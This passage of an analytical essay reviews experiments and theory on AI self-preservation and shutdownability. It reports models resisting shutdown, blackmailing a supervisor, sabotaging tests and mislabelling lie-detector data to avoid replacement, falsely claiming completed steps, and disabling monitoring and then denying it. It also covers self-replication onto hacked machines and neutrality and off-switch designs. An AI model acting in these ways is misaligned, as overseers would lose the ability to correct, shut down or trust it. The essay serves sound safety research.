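The planner and the owner could also support each other's plans for growth. Suppose a second site costs $10 million, and would save the owner $6 million in flood damage and bring in $6 million from new customers. Neither benefit alone covers the cost, so the planner has a good reason to tell the owner about the customers, even though it aims only to avoid flood damage. They would stop agreeing if the owner found a more profitable use for the servers.

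### Does planning speed up the outside process?

Landry calls instrumental convergence an accelerator of substrate-needs convergence. *evolution is dumb and slow right*, a short defence of the thesis, describes one way this could work. Random mutations mostly damage working code, but a learning system makes changes to its code that are far from random, which gives selection much better material to act on.

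Suppose a system tries 100 changes a year. If one random change in 1,000 makes its parts last longer, it will find one such improvement every ten years. If planning raises the success rate to one in ten, it will find ten a year.

This helps Landry's argument only if the planner seeks the changes that selection would favour. A planner that wants forecasts would adopt a more durable fan, but would have no reason to adopt a change that made the centre larger without making the forecasts better or more secure. Planning could then limit selection. A commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed* argues that an intelligent system could run many copies of itself that check one another's software and switch off any corrupted copy.

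Ellen replies that methods for correcting simple errors, such as a flipped bit, don't carry over to more ambiguous ones. If ten copies each miss 10% of errors independently, only one error in ten billion gets past all of them. But if 1% of errors look harmless to every copy, that 1% gets through however many copies there are. Over-ordering spare parts could easily be an error of this kind, because it looks like prudence. The commenter is probably right about most corruption, but growth that resembles good maintenance would be much harder to catch.

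### Would the process stop without people?

Rutt objected that the whole process is embedded in economics and politics. Without them, he said, a feed-forward network wouldn't decide to make itself smarter. He suggested an agreement to forbid self-modification and any growth that people hadn't directed. Landry accepted that people start the process, and that such an agreement would seem to work in the short term.

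Landry answers that people will gradually remove themselves. Companies will automate whatever they can, and nobody will pay to train for work that machines do. Rutt thought people would often welcome this, since he would rather sit on a beach with a cigar than do a dirty job that a robot could do. People could try to keep control of the machines' design and supply chains, but Landry expects some changes to slip past them. Each one makes the machinery slightly better at persisting, and he compares the process to a ratchet because it moves only one way.

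Suppose the machinery depends on 100 essential jobs, and each year people automate 5% of those they still do. They would still do about eight of the jobs after fifty years and only one after ninety. If that last job is essential, people can stop the machinery by refusing to do it, just as they could have in the first year. Their power to stop it would last more than ninety years and then disappear. Rutt pointed out that there must be a "phase change" at which the machines no longer need people, and this example shows how abrupt it could be. People might become less willing to use their power, though, as they came to depend on what the machines produced.

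The ratchet argument also requires that automated jobs never return to people. If people took back 5% of the automated jobs each year, they would end up doing about half of the jobs indefinitely. Companies have little reason to give jobs back while machines are cheaper, but prices and policies could change. The mathematics of selection doesn't rule out a law that requires people to do certain jobs, although Landry says that the mathematics of evolution makes the removal of people inevitable.

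He expects even the richest owners to lose control eventually, because a ruler who fears being overthrown won't teach an heir how to run the machinery. This argument seems weaker than the one about workers, since the ruler could train employees instead.

Landry adds that even if the machines were only a tenth as smart as people, they could have the structure they needed to maintain and reproduce themselves. Bacteria do this with no intelligence, so he is right that it's possible. But bacteria inherit everything they need to make more bacteria, while machines would first have to get their mines, factories and repair robots from people.

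## What experiments on AI systems have found

Researchers have placed language models in situations where somebody is about to switch them off or replace them, and some models have interfered. The reason is much harder to establish, because at least four explanations fit this behaviour.

Suppose the weather service's planner blocks a shutdown while preparing tomorrow's forecast. It may be keeping itself running as a means of finishing the task, as Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments predict. It may be pushing past whatever obstructs the task, without considering its own existence. It may be imitating human writing, which includes many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. Or training may have given it a preference for survival, which would remain even when it had no work left. A model could resist for any of the last three reasons even if Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments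 were wrong.

### A shutdown during a maths task

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and a command that fetched each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable of the thirteen models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

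Palisade told the models to solve the problems, and nothing suggested that the shutdown would do more than interrupt this work. An added instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When Palisade made clear that the instruction applied even in the middle of a task, Grok 4's rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% when Palisade told the model that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

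The researchers behind Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suspected that the models simply didn't know which instruction mattered more. They ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version:

| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no mention of shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice to comply with a shutdown | 84% |
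| Shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The team counted any delay as a failure, so the 93% in the first version includes runs in which the model only tried to save its work or submit its answers early. The last three versions had no failures in 1,000 runs, so the true failure rate in them is probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in those versions.

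The last version is the most informative because the model had finished its work and had no reason to stay on except to keep running. A strong preference for survival should have shown up there. The result doesn't show whether models resist shutdown as a means of completing the task or because they simply persist at it, since both reasons end when the task does. It also doesn't rule out a weak preference for survival. *SurvAIval* reports Palisade's finding that telling models they would never run again modestly increased sabotage among those that already resisted.

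The models may also have detected that they were being tested. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply with the original instructions, its output included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. When Gemini was told in advance to comply, it failed less often, but 89% of those failures included the same speculation.

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post disagreed that ambiguity explained the results. In the commenter's view, the models could infer that avoiding shutdown would help with the task, as instrumental convergence predicts, but gave priority to a clear instruction. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a "narrow" form of instrumental convergence, in which a particular shutdown blocks a particular task, but were not evidence of a general tendency to self-preservation. The commenter answered that the theory needs only the narrow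 form, because the same reasoning applies to many tasks.

The commenter is right about the theory, but the experiment can't show how strong this reasoning will become in more capable models, or whether a clear instruction will still outweigh it.

### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave models office jobs at fictional companies. In its best-known scenario, Claude Opus 4 could work out from emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Rules against such behaviour made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

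Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55.1% of the runs in which its output described the situation as real, and in 6.5% of those in which its output described it as a test. This suggests that the blackmail wasn't just an attempt to meet the testers' apparent expectations. But this comparison relies on the model's own classification of the runs, so some other difference between them could have affected both that classification and the model's behaviour.

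Models also misbehaved when their goal conflicted with the company's new direction. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, reports that all 16 models in the study leaked confidential documents at least sometimes. The rates ranged from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 6% for GPT-4o to 99% or 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models. Since a conflict over goals was enough to cause leaks, they are better evidence that models protect an assigned goal than that they value survival.

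Anthropic later traced the blackmail largely to imitation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether an unrelated part of training had had a bad side effect, or whether safety training had left a gap. They concluded that a gap was mainly responsible. Safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and hadn't covered situations in which the model could act through tools. The model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, when it learned to predict huge amounts of text. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil.

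In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the prompt was not called Claude. This is the best evidence that the model was not only working out how to reach its goal. If it had been, it should have behaved the same under either name, because the name changes neither the task nor the threat.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to be about blackmail. This is weaker evidence about the cause, because the stories may have taught the model better values regardless of what had made it misbehave before.

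The behaviour can be harmful even if it is imitation, because a model that plays a character who fears deletion could send a threat to a real supervisor. The model could also combine imitation with planning, since characters in stories often have good reasons for staying alive.

### Agents that need energy

Most of these tests give the model a task, so it is hard to tell whether a model that stays on is protecting the task or itself. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, mostly left out the task. They placed eight models in a simulated world and told them only what was around them and what they could do. An agent uses one unit of energy to stay still and two to move, and it dies when it has none left. It can gather energy, share it, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

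In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each, and the world contained no other energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the prompt described the world as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

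The agents had no task, so it is hard to explain the attacks as a means to completing one or as persistence at one. Imitation could explain them, because an agent starving next to a rival is a familiar situation in fiction. The effect of the word "game" fits imitation well, but it also fits a preference for survival, since a player who dies in a game hasn't really died. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, so each may come from only six trials.

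In another experiment, the researchers did give agents a task, telling them to fetch treasure either along a safe path or through deadly poison. For three of the eight models, compliance fell from 100% to 33% when the path was poisoned. Three others still complied every time. Their agents made about half as much progress as they did on the safe path, which suggests that the poison killed them on the way. If so, an agent that refused to enter the poison lost nothing, because it couldn't have brought back the treasure anyway. A better test would let the agent deliver the treasure before it died.

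The same world offers some evidence about growth. When energy was plentiful, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. But reproduction was one of the few actions available, so an agent that merely tried its options would also have multiplied. In a different experiment, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly settled down once they had enough energy and could no longer reproduce, whereas GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

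### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Tests that use dramatic scenarios may not show how a model behaves in ordinary work. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used seven routine computing jobs instead. Each had an official procedure and a shortcut that, in most versions, broke the rules. In one job, a cloud service is running out of budget, and the agent can ask for an extension or take credits from another team without approval. In another, the agent's machine will go out of service before the work is submitted, and the agent can ask for more time or interfere with the shutdown.

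The ten models together took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The researchers also changed one condition at a time. When the official procedure couldn't work, the rate rose from 4 runs in 210 to 37 in 210. When the rules allowed the shortcut but it no longer helped with the job, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often than when it was both allowed and useful. Adding a threat to the agent's existence made almost no difference.

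This pattern is evidence against the agents having a preference for survival, at least in these jobs. They could be treating survival as a means to finishing the task, or they could just be persisting at the task. In about nine out of ten cases the researchers confirmed, the agent had tried the official procedure first, so it usually broke a rule only after getting stuck. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers gave them an approved way to report that they were stuck. A reminder of the rules worked equally well.

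The budget job also tested whether models acquire resources. In one run, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and moved 500 from another team, noting that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1 broke the rules but took only what the job required. An agent trying to build up resources for later would have had reason to take more.

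Other work suggests that pressure in the prompt strongly affects whether models scheme to preserve themselves. According to Fortune (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that such scheming dropped to almost nothing when the prompt didn't stress the importance of the model's goal. The team added that companies almost never stress a goal's importance this way in practice.

### Decisions about the agent itself

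SurvAIval, from Carnegie Mellon University, found much higher rates in November 2026 by letting agents make decisions about their own future. A simulated person raises a problem, the agent learns that the solution would shut down, replace, restrict or retrain it, and the person then leaves the decision to the agent. Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, agents showed self-preservation 26.4% of the time. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 61% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the cases, the person didn't get the outcome they needed.

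Some of these cases are milder than the total suggests. In 43% of its cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person, which many people would want it to do. The researchers counted this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision. Other agents may have failed to act because they weren't capable enough. But in 35% of all cases an agent promised to take the required step and never did, and in another 9% it claimed to have taken a step it hadn't. Someone reading only the conversation transcript would have missed many of these failures.

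The study's most useful results come from pairs of scenarios in which the agent faces the same decision, but only one scenario has consequences for the agent itself. In one pair, agents labelled transcripts that researchers would use to train a lie detector. They mislabelled deceptive transcripts 21% of the time when the detector would monitor them, and 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. In another pair, agents deliberately failed a knowledge test 24% of the time when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and 5% when it would not.

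Persistence at the task can't easily explain these differences, because the tasks were the same and the agents did worse at them. Something about the consequences for the agent itself affected its behaviour. A preference for survival could explain this, but a model playing a character who fears deletion might behave the same way, and so might a planner whose goal was to keep working.

Two other comparisons suggest that agents often protect something besides themselves. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed self-preservation 10% of the time, but 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents opposed a cost cut 64% of the time when it would remove an ordinary tool, compared with 51% when it would remove the agent itself.

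The agents' stated reasons changed in a similar way. When the threat was a restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of runs in which agents resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, but these would be unlikely to track the changes in the scenario so closely if they had nothing to do with the behaviour.

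The agents resisted most often when the decision was to give up access or computing power. All 15 models did so, at an average rate of 69%. This is the closest the study comes to testing growth, although keeping resources is different from seeking more. The finding may depend on a few scenarios, because some types of decision had only two.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that a threat to the agent's existence had almost no effect, while SurvAIval found that replacing deletion with restriction cut the share of cases in which an agent blocked the desired outcome from 24% to 12%. The studies' designs may explain the difference. In most of the first study's routine jobs, the agent was doing other work while under threat, whereas in SurvAIval it was deciding its own fate. The effect also varied by model. Claude Haiku 5.5's rate of blocking fell by 39 percentage points when the stakes were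 lower, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed.

Some models also protect other models. In a 2026 study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI it had worked well with, even though the prompt didn't stress the importance of any goal. The researchers suggested that models may have learned from human data to protect others (Fortune, 2026). Protecting another system doesn't obviously help the model itself survive, so imitation or a general reluctance to cause harm seems a more likely explanation than self-preservation.

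### How far the evidence reaches

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too. But Thorstad gives four reasons why Palisade's experiment provides little evidence about whether such systems would still resist if carrying on would cause a catastrophe. The task could do no significant harm, and it was only one task in one study. Most of the resistance that remained after an instruction to allow shutdown came from Grok 4, and even clearer instructions removed the resistance that Google DeepMind observed.

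SurvAIval largely addresses the complaint about relying on a single task and a single model, since it covers 142 scenarios and found self-preservation in every model it tested. Some scenarios also involve harm to people. In one, a hospital pharmacy's agent has to report faults in its own dose checks. But no scenario threatens a catastrophe, and the person says nothing more after handing over the decision. The study therefore can't show whether these agents would have obeyed a clear order, which is where Google DeepMind's evidence is strongest.

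A broader review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), was similarly cautious. It rated 19 studies on whether they measured what they were meant to, covered all of it, and would apply outside the laboratory. None scored highly on the last criterion. The review judged the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a rating of its quality and direction, not an estimate of probability. It includes only systems available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't cover the newer models in SurvAIval.

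### Can models copy themselves, and would they?

Uuk and colleagues judged the evidence on self-copying "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed had conflicting results. The evidence on whether AI systems can copy themselves has since become much stronger.

*RepliBench* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, divides self-copying into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, running them on a new computer, getting money or computing power, and staying on that computer without people regaining control. The best of seven models had more than a 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, though its success rate per attempt could be as low as 7%. None of the models passed the identity checks.

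An agent that is good at each step of a task may still fail at the whole task. If it completes each of 20 steps 90% of the time, it will complete all 20 in only 12% of attempts. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes later results, from 2025, in which models were good at obtaining money and computing power but still struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

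In 2026 Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could break into computers on a deliberately vulnerable network and start a working copy of a model there. It reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, though both were copying the weights of Qwen, an open model, and not their own. Qwen models copying Qwen weights succeeded in between 6% and 33% of attempts. The researchers said that autonomous self-replication was "no longer hypothetical" (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*).

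Because the copies run Qwen, further copying would succeed at Qwen's rate, not Opus's. If people eventually find and delete every copy, the number of copies grows only if each one first makes more than one new copy. That takes more than three attempts on average at a 33% success rate, and about 17 at 6%.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reported tests at Anthropic on cheap household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole self-replication process in a simplified test. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the simplified tests left out some security steps. Models small enough to run on such devices could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.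 Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Copies spread across household devices would be hard to shut down because they could not all be switched off from one place, though they might take days to double in number.

None of these results shows that a model would copy itself without being told to. The AI Security Institute says that even a perfect score on RepliBench wouldn't show this. When Opus 4.6 copies Qwen, it is copying a different model, not preserving itself. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using these abilities than about models acting on their own.

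Two test designs come closer to measuring a tendency. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) test whether agents managing a realistic computer service copy themselves without being asked, for example when demand becomes too high for one agent to handle.

But copying is often the right response to high demand. If the load requires 15 copies and the agent makes 15, it has done what a simple scaling rule written by the weather service's engineers might have done. It would be more revealing if the agent made 20 copies, put some where its operators couldn't reach them, or kept all 15 running after demand had fallen.

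### Telling the explanations apart

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports two cases that arose outside a planned experiment. OpenAI said in October 2026 that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission, and one later denied what it had done. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

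Over-persistence is plausible, because an agent determined to finish a job may treat a monitor as an obstacle. But an agent trying to avoid correction would also weaken its monitoring. The denial looks suspicious, though models also give false accounts of their work when they have little to hide. OpenAI could repeat the tasks with a monitor that doesn't interfere with the work. Over-persistence would be the better explanation if the agents left that monitor alone, but something else would probably be responsible if they still weakened it.

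Each of the four explanations predicts a different pattern when researchers change the situation:

| Change to the test | Means to the task | Persistence at the task | Imitation | Preference for survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task is already finished | Stops resisting | Stops resisting | Depends on the story | Still resists |
| Another system will finish the task equally well | Stops resisting | Still resists | Depends on the story | Still resists |
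| The shutdown affects a tool the task needs, not the model | Still resists | Still resists | Probably resists less | Stops resisting |
| The same choice comes up in dull paperwork | Still resists | Still resists | Resists less | Still resists |

Researchers would have to combine these changes, because no single row separates all four explanations. A planner that expected more work later might resist even after finishing the present task, so the test would also have to make clear that no more was coming. The instructions should stay clear and unchanged throughout, because confusion about priorities could otherwise hide the other effects.

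Most of these tests also supply the model's goal in the prompt, where another sentence can override it. In a harder test, researchers would train a goal into the model and then order it to stop. To test for imitation, they could train two copies of a model on the same tasks but give only one of them stories about AIs that resist shutdown. They could probably also use invented documents, like those of Højmark and colleagues, to convince one copy that a shutdown would be permanent and another that it would be brief.

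In such tests, reliably telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes more than 400 runs of each version, and some of the simulated-world trials had only about six. The models must also take the situation seriously. In SurvAIval, the researchers could read the reasoning of three models, and two of them called almost every scenario a test. Those two showed self-preservation anyway, and telling agents outright that they were in a test reduced the rate only from 68% to 60%. Even so, a model might behave differently when the shutdown is real. Uuk and colleagues point out that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviours may be impossible, because responsible researchers wouldn't give a model a real chance to escape.

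## Whether design or control can hold the tendency back

A clear instruction may be enough to hold the tendency back in a model that gets its task from the prompt, but it may not work on a planner that learned its goal in training. The planner's builders would have to change the goal itself or how it reasons about being switched off.

### Goals with a deadline

A planner protects itself because it has future work to lose, so one remedy is to limit how much future work it cares about. Suppose the data centre's planner cares only about this year's forecasts, and the weather service gives it a new goal every January. Even at the start of the year, a 5% risk of shutdown then means an expected loss of only about 18 forecasts. The planner would not give up 100 forecasts to lock out the operator, though it might have done so with 10,000 at stake. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen and colleagues,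 2026) lists, among earlier proposals, a stronger version in which the agent prefers to shut down once its time is up.

A deadline does little to prevent resistance that sacrifices few forecasts. If locking out the operator means losing only one forecast, a 5% risk that the operator will cut the power makes the lockout worthwhile whenever more than 20 forecasts remain. If the operator is certain to cut the power on 1 January, the planner would give up as many as 364 forecasts to prevent it.

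The deadline also removes the planner's reason to order bearings in December for the spring, which the weather service wanted it to do. The weather service could order them itself, or it could expand the planner's goal to include having the equipment in good condition on 31 December. But the expanded goal would give the planner a reason to stop anyone from dismantling the equipment in November.

### Agents that are neutral about shutdown

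The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to remove the incentive altogether. The aim in *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) is an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents satisfying some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give up something else they value to do so.

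Keeping a planner indifferent to shutdown is difficult because a small change in its prospects can give it a preference. Suppose the builders make shutdown worth exactly as much to the planner as the 10,000 forecasts it still expects to make. If a new server raises the expected number to 10,001, the planner prefers to keep running. If a server breaks and the number falls to 9,990, it prefers to be shut down and might press the shutdown button itself.

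*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that would have no preference between any two futures that end in shutdown at different times, however much better one of them became. They would have ordinary preferences between futures of the same length. Similarly, someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the mint comes with chocolate chips, although they would always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

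From this and a few other conditions, Thornley derives neutrality: the agent never pays to change when shutdown is likely to come. Suppose the weather service will close the centre after either one year or two, and the planner could spend 100 days locking out the operator to make the later date more likely:

| Choice | Forecasts if closed after one year | Forecasts if closed after two years | Average |
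|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the operator alone | 365 (90% likely) | 730 (10% likely) | 401.5 |
| Lock the operator out | 265 (10% likely) | 630 (90% likely) | 593.5 |

An ordinary planner locks the operator out because doing so gives a higher average. A neutral planner compares the two choices separately for each closing date. Locking the operator out is worse for both dates, so the neutral planner leaves the operator alone.

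Such a planner could still look after its equipment. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so a failed power cable wouldn't count. The planner would still order the second power line unless it expected an early shutdown, but it wouldn't use any resources to keep the operator away from the switch.

Cullen and colleagues trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, for neutrality by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing futures of the same length. They then gave the models 500 multiple-choice problems of a kind that the training hadn't included, in which a model could accept a lower score at every length to make a later shutdown more likely. The average probability of doing so fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have raised its score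 at every length, so it seems to have learned a cruder rule than neutrality. Picking an answer from a list is also very different from leaving a real operator alone during months of work.

Neutrality has gaps even in theory. Thornley imagines an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button, just because the site is convenient. Several shutdown buttons would deal with that. An agent might also build helpers that resist shutdown on its behalf. Exact copies of a neutral agent would be neutral too, and Thornley expects other capable helpers to be hard to build and fairly easy to watch for.

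Neutrality is harder to rely on when survival would be evidence of the agent's own ability. Suppose the planner thinks that if it locked out the operator and was still running in the second year, it must be far more capable than it had believed, and could issue twice as many forecasts. The lockout then looks better when only two-year outcomes are compared, so neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of ability, so the agent would make only feeble attempts. That is reassuring if feeble attempts fail, which depends on how well people guard the switch.

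Neutral agents can also be reckless, because they ignore how their choices affect when they are shut down. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and will add another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It is shut down 99% of the time after stealing and 1% of the time after honest work. Honest work is worth $100 on average and theft only $3, but the agent steals, because theft brings in more if it is shut down ($2 rather than $1) and more if it isn't ($102 rather than $101). People could then shut it down and train it not to steal, and it wouldn't resist, but this wouldn't be enough if the first reckless act did permanent damage.

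Thornley concedes a further problem called managing the news. A neutral agent may arrange in advance for a robot to block shutdown if the agent's prospects turn out to be good. In a worked example, this raises the average payoff among the longest futures from $2.50 to about $3.33, so the agent builds the robot. Thornley thinks such cases are unlikely to cause much trouble in practice.

Thorstad objects to the loss of performance, which he calls a high safety tax. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will have more money if they don't pay their taxes. A neutral planner that could stay on for another year by pressing a button would choose at random whether to press it, however valuable the extra year was. This may matter little for a data centre, since the owner can decide how long it runs. It would matter more for a rescue robot that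 was out of contact and had to decide for itself whether to carry on.

### Planners that are unsure what people want

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues design an agent that still pursues results but is uncertain which results people want. In their off-switch game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

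Suppose the planner could divert a stream to cool its servers. It calculates a 60% chance that this would benefit people by 100 units and a 40% chance that it would harm them by 100. Acting at once is worth 20 on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the operator knows whether the diversion would be good or bad, waiting for the operator's decision is worth 60 on average, because the operator will allow the diversion only if it is good. The planner therefore gains 40 on average by leaving the off switch working instead of acting at once.

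Operators make mistakes, though. Let p be the planner's confidence that the action is good, where p is more than half, and let e be the chance that the operator judges wrongly. If the possible benefit and harm are equal, waiting is worth p − e and acting at once is worth 2p − 1, both as fractions of the benefit. So

**the planner waits if e < 1 − p**

or in words, if the operator is less likely to be wrong than the planner is. A planner that is 60% sure will tolerate an operator who is wrong 39% of the time. One that is 99% sure will act on its own unless the operator is wrong less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that if the person isn't fully rational, the robot will keep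 its off switch only if it is uncertain.

The safeguard could therefore fade as the planner learns. After ten years of watching the weather service, it may be very sure of what people want but wrong about it. Builders could keep it unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes a robot less useful. They also point out that, in their game, the robot can learn about people's wishes only from the person at the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide.

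Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, or might value it but still fail to learn people's actual preferences. Earlier models of the problem also assume that people know everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, and find that even an AI helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid shutdown. For example, the planner might see signs of a cyclone that the operator can't see, and expect the operator to cut off a warning that looks like a false alarm. The planner might be right, but without that information the operator can't tell it from a planner that is mistaken.

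### Writing the rule down

Companies can also train models to accept shutdown. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026), Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct of September 2026 requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

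A rule against resisting shutdown is harder to teach than it looks. Thornley points out that an agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, while one that avoids it by doing good work is not, so the agent has to understand what people would object to. But the rule can be useful even if it works imperfectly, because a neutral agent doesn't resist shutdown when resisting has a downside for it, and even a weak, inconsistent aversion to resisting adds to that downside.

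### Barriers to the outside route

Even if a planner accepts every shutdown request, the centre that houses it can still be enlarged by its owners, or selection can still act on the centre's parts. To interrupt that pressure, people would have to control repair, redesign or copying.

People could keep control of repair by making some essential part themselves. This gives them a veto only if the machinery has no large store of the part. Suppose the data centre runs two servers that each fail once a year, and people stop delivering replacements. Ten spares would keep both servers going for about five years, and one spare for about six months. A law that required servers to be made by people but let the data centre stockpile them would give people much less control than it seemed to.

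People could also insist on approving every change a system makes to itself, but reviewing them all takes a lot of work. If the centre proposes 1,000 changes a day and a reviewer can study 20, the weather service must hire 50 reviewers or slow the centre down. A rival that skipped the reviews would improve faster, so the law might have to require them. Finally, owners can retire variants that spread, provided they remove copies faster than the copies multiply.

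Landry replies with the ratchet argument again, that such barriers leak and the leaks add up. *The Control Problem* adds that selection will work against any barrier people impose. In animals, a barrier between the blood and the sperm-producing tissue helps keep viruses out, and evolution preserved it because it helped their ancestors have healthy young. A barrier that only restrains machinery does not help the machinery spread, so Ellen expects selection to remove it.

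That seems right for self-sufficient machinery that makes its own copies, but until then people can refuse to build any design without the barrier.

The chance that a barrier eventually fails depends on whether people keep improving it. At a constant 1% risk per year, it has a 63% chance of failing within a century and a 99% chance within 500 years. But if people learn from near misses and halve the yearly risk every decade, the chance that it ever fails is only about 18%.

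People can also repair small leaks. If ten harmful changes slip through each year and nobody finds them, there will be 5,000 after 500 years. If a yearly audit removes a fifth of those present, the number levels off at 40. But if one of the ten each year is of a kind that no audit can recognize, 500 of those will accumulate over the same period. Landry's argument requires that such undetectable leaks exist and that they matter.

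### The control loop

The fifth of Petillo's nine steps makes a more general claim, that preserving a system's original goals takes more control than any system can have. To support it, *The Control Problem* describes control as a loop with five stages and alleges a limit at each. Suppose the centre has become self-sufficient, and has to keep a solvent from its chip factory out of a river that people drink from:

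| Stage | At the river | Alleged limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Measure the solvent in the water | Sensors miss distant effects, pick up noise, and discard detail when they store data |
| Model | Represent how the solvent spreads and decays | The surroundings are more complex than the machinery modelling them, and the system can't know what it will learn later |
| Simulate | Work out next month's concentration | Small errors can grow rapidly, and some processes have no shortcut that would predict them faster than they happen |
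| Compare | Check the result against a safe level | The system must weigh very different effects against one another, and people disagree about the weights |
| Correct | Close a valve | Correction takes time, and local equipment can't undo effects that have spread widely |

Ellen argues that misses compound from stage to stage. If each of the five stages handles 90% of harmful effects, together they handle only 59%. The arithmetic is right for a single pass, but a loop runs repeatedly. If every pass independently caught 59% of what remained, only about 1% would be left after five passes. Repetition doesn't help with an effect the system misses every time, such as a second pollutant it has no sensor for.

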